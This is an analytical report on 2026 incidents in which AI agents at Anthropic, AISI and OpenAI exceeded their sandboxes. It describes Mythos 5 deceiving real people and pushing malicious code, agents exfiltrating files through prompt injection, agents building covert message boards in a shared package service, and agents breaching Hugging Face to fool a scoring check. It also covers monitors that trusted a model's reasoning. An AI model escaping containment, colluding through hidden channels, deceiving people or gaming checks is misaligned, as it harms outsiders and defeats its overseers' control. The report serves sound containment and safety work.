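Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, acknowledges that the company had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, while it added more layers.

The omission is odd because Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security. This work included setting its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, an enforced limit that the tests lacked. The company wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by third parties. The separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access, also took place outside Anthropic's own systems.

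The new rules apply to every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test has to run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and the evaluator has to verify this before every evaluation. Before that, the model under test should examine the configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The escape attempt should take place under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The evaluator must also confirm that the challenge can be solved, because several of these models looked elsewhere when their target was missing.

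Another rule addresses the false sentence in the prompt. Evaluators should now state which targets and actions are in scope, and phrase the boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". This small change turns a claim about the network into an instructed limit, which still applies if the network turns out to be open.

Verification before each test is the most important of these changes. It checks what would otherwise be assumed about the network, and repeating it matters because somebody may have changed the configuration since the last run. It does not catch changes made during a test, which could happen in runs that last a day or more. Anthropic therefore asks partners to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and to end any run that goes out of scope. If a partner promises to verify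 the sandbox but Anthropic does not see the results, Anthropic is still assuming that the limit is in place.

An AI monitor can fail if it trusts the reasoning of the model it monitors. When Anthropic ran an existing AI monitor over the old transcripts, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the explanation in the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic's new blocking monitors, which can stop an action before it runs, reliably caught the incidents, but Anthropic built them after it knew what the incidents looked like. A firewall doesn't read the model's reasoning, so the model's explanations can't change what it blocks.

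### The October cut-off

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes more cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, so at least one enforced limit had a gap. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the actions much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

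One of them was a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), this tip finally led Anthropic to disconnect all its internal evaluations from the internet until it has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring can stop such actions. It had already disconnected some of its riskiest cyber evaluations. In many of the cases, the task had been ambiguous or impossible, as in the earlier incidents.

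The cut-off is cruder than monitoring but easier to defend, because nobody has to judge which web requests are harmless. It is stronger evidence of containment if the network now blocks outgoing traffic than if engineers only removed the tools for browsing the web.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the cut-off applies to internal evaluations, although the actions occurred in both tests and internal use. The cut-off also makes the tests less informative, because a model's good behavior without a connection does not show how it would behave with one. Anthropic had raised this difficulty in July, when it called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of live internet access against the risk.

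## Permitted access that reached further than intended: three cases

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran hacking tests with a live internet connection, which it had opened on purpose to make the tests more realistic. The sandbox held throughout, but Claude Mythos 5 used the connection to deceive real people and to try to plant malicious code in a real project.

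Unlike in Anthropic's tests, where someone had left a route open by mistake, the agent used access its owner had approved, but for a purpose the owner had not considered. The same thing apparently happened to OpenAI with agents that could only read the web, and it happened to Anthropic with a product whose code could contact only a short list of addresses.

### AISI's test: a connection for downloading tools

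According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises, to compare a new range with one it already used. There were 122 runs in all. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer, which kept it away from the rest of AISI's systems. AISI gave the agents open internet access to let them download tools and to match the access a capable human attacker would have. OpenAI, whose models were among those tested, gives the same two reasons. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as Anthropic does in its own tests.

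AISI did not tell the agents to stay off other people's systems or to avoid manipulating people. It writes that until then it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training meant to make a model act as its developers intend) needed such instructions. There was an enforced limit between the agents and AISI's internal network. For everybody else's systems, AISI had not set even an instructed limit and was relying on an expectation about how the models would behave.

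Between 25 and 28 July, agents went outside the exercise in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counts 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere, because a single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions during one long effort.

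That agent tried to get malicious code into a public project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent messages to real people, some with harmful files. Another of the 19 actions was a public offer on GitHub to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials left there.

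The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public, suspicious of it, opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it concedes that several cases came close and that human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, prevented harm. The people who were vigilant did not know about the test.

No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or to attack AISI. If AISI had claimed in a safety case that the agents could not reach its internal systems, the claim would have been true and the sandbox would have been good evidence for it. But the sandbox would not have been evidence that the test could not hurt outsiders. People use the word "contained" for both claims, which makes it easy to infer the second from the first.

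AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A more skilled agent can reach more through the same open connection, and an earlier model might not have managed to pose as several people at once. A safety case that lists only the connection as an affordance will not account for the agent's skill.

In some runs, AISI's misconfigured prompt contributed by making the agent wrongly believe it had to go beyond its scope to solve the challenge. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. As in Anthropic's tests, both points are more relevant to the model's conduct than to the containment.

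The security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it started, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this kind of test while it ran. It is now adding some, and building "fine-grained network controls" into its cyber ranges. Staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI already used such controls in all its evaluations except those in which it asked agents to attack systems.

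### DSEwiki: agents that could only read the web

One way to restrict an agent's open internet connection is to let it read but not write. OpenAI seems to have tried this in the spring of 2026 with agents that had the harmless job of looking up answers on the web under time pressure. The agents posted thousands of messages on DSEwiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that had been edited about 20 times in the previous ten years.

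The day after the story broke, OpenAI said the agents were its own, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). What its network policy allowed and what its engineers intended are less certain. The account of both comes from collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, written by the four researchers who found the posts. They could see what the agents had posted in public but none of OpenAI's internal records, and they call their reconstruction a "best guess".

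On their reconstruction, the sandbox allowed requests that fetch a web page and blocked requests that submit something to one. The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* calls this "the obvious control". Fetching a page is not supposed to change the site, but *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that this is only a convention. DSEwiki's 25-year-old software did not follow it and accepted edits through the kind of request that the sandbox treated as reading.

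The first successful edit came on 24 May. Activity jumped on 16 June and stopped almost completely on 22 June, a day after visits from internet addresses that the researchers link to OpenAI. The researchers found about 18,000 posts across this wiki and a few other sites. Agents used the posts to ask one another for answers and pool their results, which let them cheat on the task.

If the researchers are right, the filter blocked everything its builders set it to block, but the claim "these agents can only read" was still false. Its truth depended on how every website handled requests, which no engineer could have checked. OpenAI could have made it true by letting the agents search a stored copy of the web instead of the live one, though a stored copy goes out of date.

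The agents also exchanged techniques for getting around the sandbox's network restrictions, and on 20 June one of them reported that a technique had worked. If so, this was a more ordinary problem, a flaw in an enforced limit, and OpenAI could repair it without reconsidering what counts as reading.

OpenAI later disclosed a related case in which the boundary was only an instruction. The task instructions limited agents to local files, but the agents could not open one another's files, so they uploaded the files to public websites (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The uploads went through, so the network can't have been enforcing the rule.

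### Claude Cowork: an approved address with more than one use

Claude Cowork is an Anthropic product for office work, and it runs on the user's computer. The user chooses a folder, and the agent's code runs in a virtual machine that can access that folder and very little else. The code's network allowlist had to include Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, because Cowork cannot work without it.

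That entry was enough to let an attacker copy a user's files. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the problem, which someone outside the company had reported. The attacker used a prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent will read, in this case a file in the user's folder. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to Anthropic's API, but into the attacker's account. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly". The software that enforced the allowlist checked where the files were going and let them through because the address was approved.

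Anthropic's engineers had approved the API's address because Cowork needed it to get answers from Claude. The API also stores files for anyone who has an account and a key, so approving the address allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

Anthropic says it had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests thinking of each entry as a "capability grant", because the agent, and anyone who misleads it, can use every function at the approved address. A single entry may therefore provide several dozen affordances, most of which nobody has considered.

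Removing the address would have disabled the product, so Anthropic kept it and restricted what the code could do there. It added a proxy, a program that inspects traffic between two others. The proxy lets a request through to the API only if it carries the token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, because these might have let the code reach many unapproved addresses through the approved one.

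Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. However, Anthropic writes that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms, the ones that operate outside the virtual machine's own operating system, would survive if the agent gained full control of the machine. The proxy presumably would not. It is an enforced limit on an agent that has been tricked into misusing a key, but a weaker limit on an agent that has taken over its environment.

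Anthropic also concludes that the software a company builds for itself is often the weakest part, because its own allowlist proxy had failed while the widely used isolation programs had worked.

That is only part of the explanation. The rule itself was wrong, so even a flawless proxy enforcing it would have let the files out.

### Where an agent may go and what it may do there

In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine work but also told it to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The model had little basis for treating the instruction as suspicious, since it came from its own user. Anthropic concludes that only limits in the environment would have prevented this, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping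 the credentials out of the agent's reach.

A rule about destinations would have worked there, because the agent didn't need to contact that address. In Cowork the agent did need the address, so the rule had to cover what the agent did after connecting. The table compares five rules an owner might set.

| Rule on outgoing traffic | What the mechanism examines | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
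| No restriction | Nothing | Whatever it has the skill to do online |
| Any site, but only requests that fetch pages | The type of request | Change sites that accept edits through such requests |
| Approved addresses only | The destination | Use every function there, in anybody's account |
| Approved addresses, with this session's credential only | The destination and the credential | Use whatever functions that credential opens |
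| No outgoing traffic | Nothing, since it blocks everything | Nothing over the network |

A list of approved addresses might not have helped AISI much. Its agents needed to download tools, and GitHub hosts many of them, so the list would probably have included GitHub. The agent could then have submitted its malicious code as it did. PyPI, where Mythos 5 published a package during Anthropic's tests, also allows both downloads and uploads. AISI's new controls will have to distinguish between actions at the same address to allow downloads but block uploads.

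Rules of that kind take more work. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a mechanism that checks only the destination cannot distinguish a download from an upload. One that checks the action has to decrypt the traffic first. Whoever writes the rules also has to know what each function at the address does. Anthropic could find this out for its own API and issue a token for each virtual machine. A company that puts GitHub on its allowlist doesn't have that control over GitHub.

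The functions can also change. Anthropic warns that a tool hosted by a third party may change its behavior at any time after a customer approves it. The same is true of a website on an allowlist. If an approved site doesn't currently accept files, the agent's inability to upload them there is an unconfigured limit. The site's owner can remove that limit by adding an upload page, without asking the agent's owner and without any change to the allowlist.

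### What broad access buys

Granting as little access as possible also has drawbacks. In AISI's test, an agent with no connection would have had to use whatever tools the testers had installed, and a poor result might have reflected their choices instead of the model's ability. A government that wants to know what criminals could do with a model learns less from such a test. The lookup task had a similar difficulty, because nobody can list the websites that hold the answers to questions they haven't written yet.

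Anthropic's products show the same trade-off. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's computer. It can do little damage there, but it also can't work on the user's files or keep a workspace between sessions. Claude Code can access the user's files, command line and network, and Anthropic thinks coding agents would be of limited use without that access.

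Anthropic found that having a person approve each action, the usual way to make broad access safer, works poorly. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets the agent read files and write inside its workspace but denies network access by default. This tighter boundary made the agent more useful because it no longer had to ask about actions that the sandbox made safe enough, and permission requests fell by 84%.

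Restricting what an agent can do can also justify giving it access to more places. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to the live system. Cowork similarly lets users share a folder as read-only, with read and write access, or with read and write access but no deletion. A user who is nervous about a folder can therefore share it with stricter limits instead of withholding it.

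AISI's two reasons for open access need different solutions. Testers can provide tools by keeping copies of common ones inside the range, or by allowing downloads and blocking submissions. Neither method can reproduce the whole internet, so a test that depends on it will still need a live connection, a stated scope, and someone watching who can stop the run.

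## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: an enforced boundary and a channel nobody had ruled out

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from their sandboxes during an internal security test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's test network had been open without anyone knowing, whereas OpenAI's agents got past a working barrier to the internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws.

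OpenAI had also meant the agents to work separately, and had given them no tool for talking to one another. But they all had access to one shared service, and from May they used it to leave each other notes, which they could do without breaking anything.

### The environment as OpenAI designed it

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the agent must turn a specified software weakness into a working attack and retrieve a flag to prove it. OpenAI switched off its classifiers, as Anthropic and AISI did for their tests, to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give this estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a review that OpenAI invited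 from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

Each agent worked in its own container, a separate space on a computer with its own files and programs. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, separate controls governed each container's network, and the rules varied from job to job. Some jobs could fetch web pages through a central cache. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" and said the only permitted use of the network was installing software packages.

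Packages are pieces of software that programmers normally download from public registries. OpenAI did not want its containers contacting those registries directly, so it used Artifactory to run an internal package service, which fetched packages from the internet and kept copies for the agents to install. This reduced the agents' direct contact with the internet, but every agent could reach the same machine, and that machine could reach the internet.

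The environment therefore relied on several kinds of limit at once.

| What OpenAI wanted | What would refuse a violation | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agents make no direct connection to the internet | Network controls outside the container | Enforced |
| The package service contacts the internet only to fetch packages | The service's own software | Enforced, but only as sound as that software |
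| Agents on separate tasks do not communicate | Container walls, but nothing in the package service | Partly enforced, partly unconfigured |
| Agents attack each target only through the specified weakness | Nothing except the agent's own compliance | Instructed |

The separation between agents is the hardest of these to classify. The containers kept agents out of each other's files. OpenAI also leaves off the collaboration tool that lets agents exchange messages in most training and testing, but this doesn't block messages sent in other ways. Wijk and colleagues understand that the package service was not designed to keep its users apart, so if anyone at OpenAI was relying on it for that, it was an assumed limit.

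### Notes in a shared service

The earliest file OpenAI knows an agent wrote to the package service in 2026 dates from 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that required online documents, but it had no internet connection. It tried to get online by attacking the package service and failed, but wrote a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent was missing a file, reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note in the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own.

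OpenAI states that the agents built this message board without exploiting a vulnerability. They used a credential that OpenAI had given all of them for installing packages, which evidently also let them store files that other agents could read. Claude Cowork's approved address also had a use that nobody had considered.

These agents already had a channel because they shared a place where they could write, so strictly speaking there was not even an unconfigured limit. The hypothetical agent that could send email without an email tool was in the same position.

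### The way past the network controls

By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them make the package service send internet requests for them. In June they found more serious flaws, one of which gave them administrator access to the service. In early July OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about, but within days the agents had found another that gave them internet access again.

The network controls themselves worked. On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. The controls blocked the connection, and the agent then reached the internet through the package service. So the statement "these agents have no direct internet access" was true and enforced, even against an agent that had already broken through one layer. But OpenAI needed the agents to have no internet access at all, which also depended on the package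 service having no serious flaws.

Marius Horatau, a security engineer, doesn't think it took remarkable AI to expose this. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), he calls it "bad design" to isolate the agents from one another and then give all of them access to a shared component with a network connection. He argues that security engineers have long assumed somebody will eventually break a sandbox, and that they plan for what happens next.

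That is a fair criticism of the argument for containment. Anybody with a diagram of the network could have seen that a single flaw in the package service might connect the agents to the internet, even though nobody could have listed the unknown flaws beforehand. The criticism is less convincing as a reason to play down the agents' ability, because they had to find several new flaws and found another after OpenAI had rebuilt the service. OpenAI now accepts that blocking direct access is not enough when agents can exploit a shared service that has outside access.

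### Why the notes weakened the boundary

What an agent learns about its surroundings is normally lost to other agents when its run ends, but the message board preserved it. According to OpenAI, the agents that first got online on 26 May relied partly on information from the board, and by 26 June agents were explicitly telling one another how to get online. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the research model behind most of the later attack started training on 11 June and could read what earlier models had left.

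The board let a large group of agents work on the same problem. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July, and estimate that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents divided up the work and reused each other's tools. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to try something that might help the others, which an agent working alone would have had no reason to do. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent would probably not have reached by itself.

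The messages also changed what agents were willing to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised its task did not cover them. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as if someone in charge had approved. Other agents read the same board, called the activity unethical and left.

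The first agents to get back onto the internet can't have learned how from the new board, because they did so on 8 July, about 16 hours before the earliest recorded message on the rebuilt service. Training may have played a part. The research model had been learning while both the old board and the internet route were available, and OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication increased over one of the training runs that produced the model.

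For a safety case, the two limits were not independent, because judging whether a barrier is strong enough requires assuming who will try to get through it. One agent with a limited budget is a weaker opponent than a thousand agents that keep notes, and OpenAI's barrier faced the weaker opponent only while the agents stayed separate. OpenAI writes that it had tested and validated the sandbox. If those tests used agents working alone, they could not have measured how well it would hold up against a group.

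### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to stop before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note asking other agents for help |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service; around this time an internal team notices the message board and disallowed internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the package service |
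| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags scanning inside the research network; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity knocks the package service offline |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI investigates, repairs the service and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up new message boards |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them |
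| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The alert of 27 June was the most striking missed chance. The staff who investigated it found that agents in a security test were using the package service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network, but the test continued. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking exercise, which may be why the alert seemed less urgent once staff had traced it to the test.

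A week later, according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not recognise that the board existed or why it mattered. By then, both the team that saw the board in May and the staff who answered the June alert had seen agents communicating, but that knowledge had not reached the people deciding whether the tests could restart.

OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It made the connection three days later, when it reported some stolen credentials to Hugging Face and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack.

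This account of the warnings comes from OpenAI alone. The outside review covered the agents' behavior, mostly from 7 July onwards, but not OpenAI's investigation, the effectiveness of its safeguards or its planned repairs. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 very long transcripts, and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read much of the material. They warn that the model made mistakes and could have misled them.

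### Closing a route and enforcing a rule

OpenAI's July repairs were competent. It took the compromised service offline, removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the paths the agents had exploited and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. It also reported the flaw to the vendor. Rebuilding the service erased the message board, though only as a side effect. At first the repairs seemed to work, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service failed on 6 July.

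On 8 July, agents found that they could still create folders in the service and that other agents could read the folder names. They put their messages in the names. This did not require the shared credential, so removing it made no difference. More than 50 agents were using the main board within a few hours of its first message.

OpenAI had closed the route the agents were using, but it wanted to prevent agents on separate tasks from exchanging any information. A mechanism that enforces this rule has to block messages in any form, including forms nobody has thought of. OpenAI's repairs blocked particular credentials, paths and requests, so anything else stayed possible. Like the old service, the rebuilt one provided no channel for communication but had nothing to block one that the agents made for themselves.

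The agents made several message boards. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had set one up in July about five hours before the main board, elsewhere in the same service. Agents used it by requesting pages with made-up names, which the service then stored where other agents could see them. The requests looked like attempts to read something, much like those sent by the agents on DSEwiki. If OpenAI had discovered and blocked the main board on 9 July, the others would still have been there.

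Reducing the agents' permissions further would probably not have helped either. Wijk and colleagues note that posting on the main board required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Agents could also see signs of one another's installations before any of them tried to communicate, because all the service's users could see the same stored material.

To enforce the rule, OpenAI would have had to make sure that nothing one agent did could change what another agent saw. It could have given each run its own copy of the package service and deleted the copy afterwards, or prepared a fixed collection of packages that agents could read but not add to. But thousands of separate copies are more work to run than one, and an agent with a fixed collection can install only the packages somebody thought to include.

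Stored material can also carry information between models that never run at the same time. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found secrets that earlier agents had left in the package service and used them to regain administrator access. Deleting the agents' accounts would not have prevented this, because the secrets let agents create new ones.

### What the agents did to Hugging Face

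The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained the highest level of control on at least one machine. They obtained credentials for several internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, they went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew where the attack came from, reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Such tampering could have spread the damage much further, because users download these files. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the credentials, went to the police and advised users to replace their access tokens as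 a precaution. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, judges the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and adds that the same behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. As in AISI's tests, people outside the company running the test had to stop the harm.

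The agents gained nothing from attacking Hugging Face. Some ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had found a way to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

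The task instructions stated clearly that agents should use only the specified weakness. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, and their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was out of scope.

### Removing the service and testing the rule again

OpenAI began its response on 20 July by closing more routes. Staff disabled 311 sections of the package service that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On the same day, OpenAI also began changing the design. It required all jobs in that research environment to run in stronger sandboxes based on virtual machines and at first blocked all their outgoing traffic. It also blocked access to the package service and later removed it from the environment, which kept agents from exploiting further flaws in the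 service, even ones OpenAI did not know about.

Under the rules that followed, high-risk jobs may not access the internet, either directly or through another system, apart from a service that supplies stored web content for particular work. Two separate layers of network controls enforce this, and neither an agent nor a service it has taken over is supposed to be able to change them. OpenAI wants the remaining layers to hold if any one fails.

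These measures slowed the company's research. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results) on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

In the technical report, OpenAI also writes, "It is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once." A security invariant is a property that must stay true through every change to a system, such as "agents on separate tasks cannot exchange information". OpenAI explains that people often break invariants by accident, because somebody makes a mistake, several unrelated changes add up over days or weeks, or an engineer alters a system without realising that it matters for security. OpenAI therefore wants AI agents to keep attacking its own environments to check whether the invariants still hold.

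The agents had also changed, as they had at AISI. The package service could already store files before May, but a less persistent model might never have used it for messages. A new model is therefore another reason to repeat the tests.

OpenAI's October report on this testing, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, describes how the company's strongest models attacked training environments built to work offline. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate across isolated tasks. These included both of the spring's failures, even though OpenAI was now looking for them. It is better for a company to find such problems in a test designed to find them, but the results show how hard the rule about communication is to enforce.

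OpenAI no longer relies on the sandbox alone. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI conceded in its November account of its safeguards that isolated environments by themselves could not contain highly capable models. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. An automatic stop limits how long a breach can last; in May and June, the agents kept their access for weeks.

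### Why a lower tendency is not a limit

OpenAI also points out that its customers do not use these models the way the test did. After the incident, it built an evaluation of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI reports that the rate "can drop over 100x" with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses in production. The technical report describes a similar result from preliminary experiments with Codex, the company's coding agent.

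A reduction of that size is valuable, and it suggests that the behavior depends heavily on how people set up and instruct the model. But the figure measures only how often the model attempts the behavior, not what would happen when it did. In this report's terms, standing instructions are an instructed limit, even if the model follows them far more reliably than it followed the rules of the test.

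OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test. If about 700 joined the attack, a hundredfold reduction applied evenly would still have left around seven. This is only a rough illustration, because OpenAI measured a different behavior and a smaller group might have achieved much less. However, a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and later discovered the first way into the company's servers, which hundreds of others then used. A low rate per agent offers less protection when all the other agents can use what one finds.

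The production figure also can't support the argument for running the test, because OpenAI had deliberately left the production settings out of it.

Some of OpenAI's other production safeguards do more than reduce an agent's tendency to take risky actions. In its auto-review system, a second model checks risky actions before they run and can block them or ask the user. This check is outside the agent, but it depends on a model's judgment and can be wrong. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested.

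Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outside reviewers, thinks relying on barriers alone is the greater danger. She told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that concentrating on the security of test environments is a "losing battle". She expects agents to be much more capable in six months and to keep looking for holes if their goals haven't changed. Her argument is a good reason to make agents less inclined to attack, since the barrier would then have fewer attacks to withstand. But a lower inclination to attack is not itself a barrier, and Cotra's own proposal includes enforced rules for every company.

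## How agents' access at AI companies widened in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's agents had to find unknown software flaws to reach the internet, but agents also gain access when people simply give it to them. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but that "today that level of access is routine."

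Anthropic does not say what had kept Claude away from those services, but it was most likely an unconfigured limit. An internal service normally rejects an agent until somebody issues it a credential, so the services were safe from Claude only as long as nobody did. A claim in May 2025 that Claude could not take down an internal service may well have been true, but it would have been false twelve months later, even though nobody had attacked anything and no mechanism had failed.

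### What Anthropic got in return

Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. It writes that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage only grows as agents gain skill and access. It widened the access anyway because its developers get more done, and because holding an agent back means giving up more once the agent can do the work of a person or a team.

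Other Anthropic research supports the claim about usefulness. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code's success rate on internal users' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. They found that human attention had become the bottleneck, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A company in that position has a strong reason to remove anything that makes an agent wait for a person.

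The weaker half of Anthropic's argument is about how likely a model is to fail. In its September tests, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions far more often than the older Opus 4.7, so a new model can be more likely to fail than its predecessor. An owner who gave an agent wide access because the current model behaves well would have to reconsider that access at each release. Anthropic does not rely on good behavior alone, and most of its May post is about limiting the damage with sandboxes and network controls.

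Anthropic has not published the decisions that gave Claude its internal access, but it has described the history of two products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, in enough detail to show how each change affected the agent's limits.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. The software around the model held each of these actions until the user answered. A permission prompt is therefore an enforced limit that the user has the authority to lift.

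Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests to run commands by August, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in the spring, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). A high approval rate alone is little evidence that users approve commands carelessly, since most commands are harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, so they do consider some requests carefully.

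Anthropic also tested directly whether people read the prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the files. That could explain a low overall rate, but the drop over the session looks like the waning attention that Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

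Many users had also switched off approval prompts in advance. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approved some commands automatically. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do most of what a command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off entirely.

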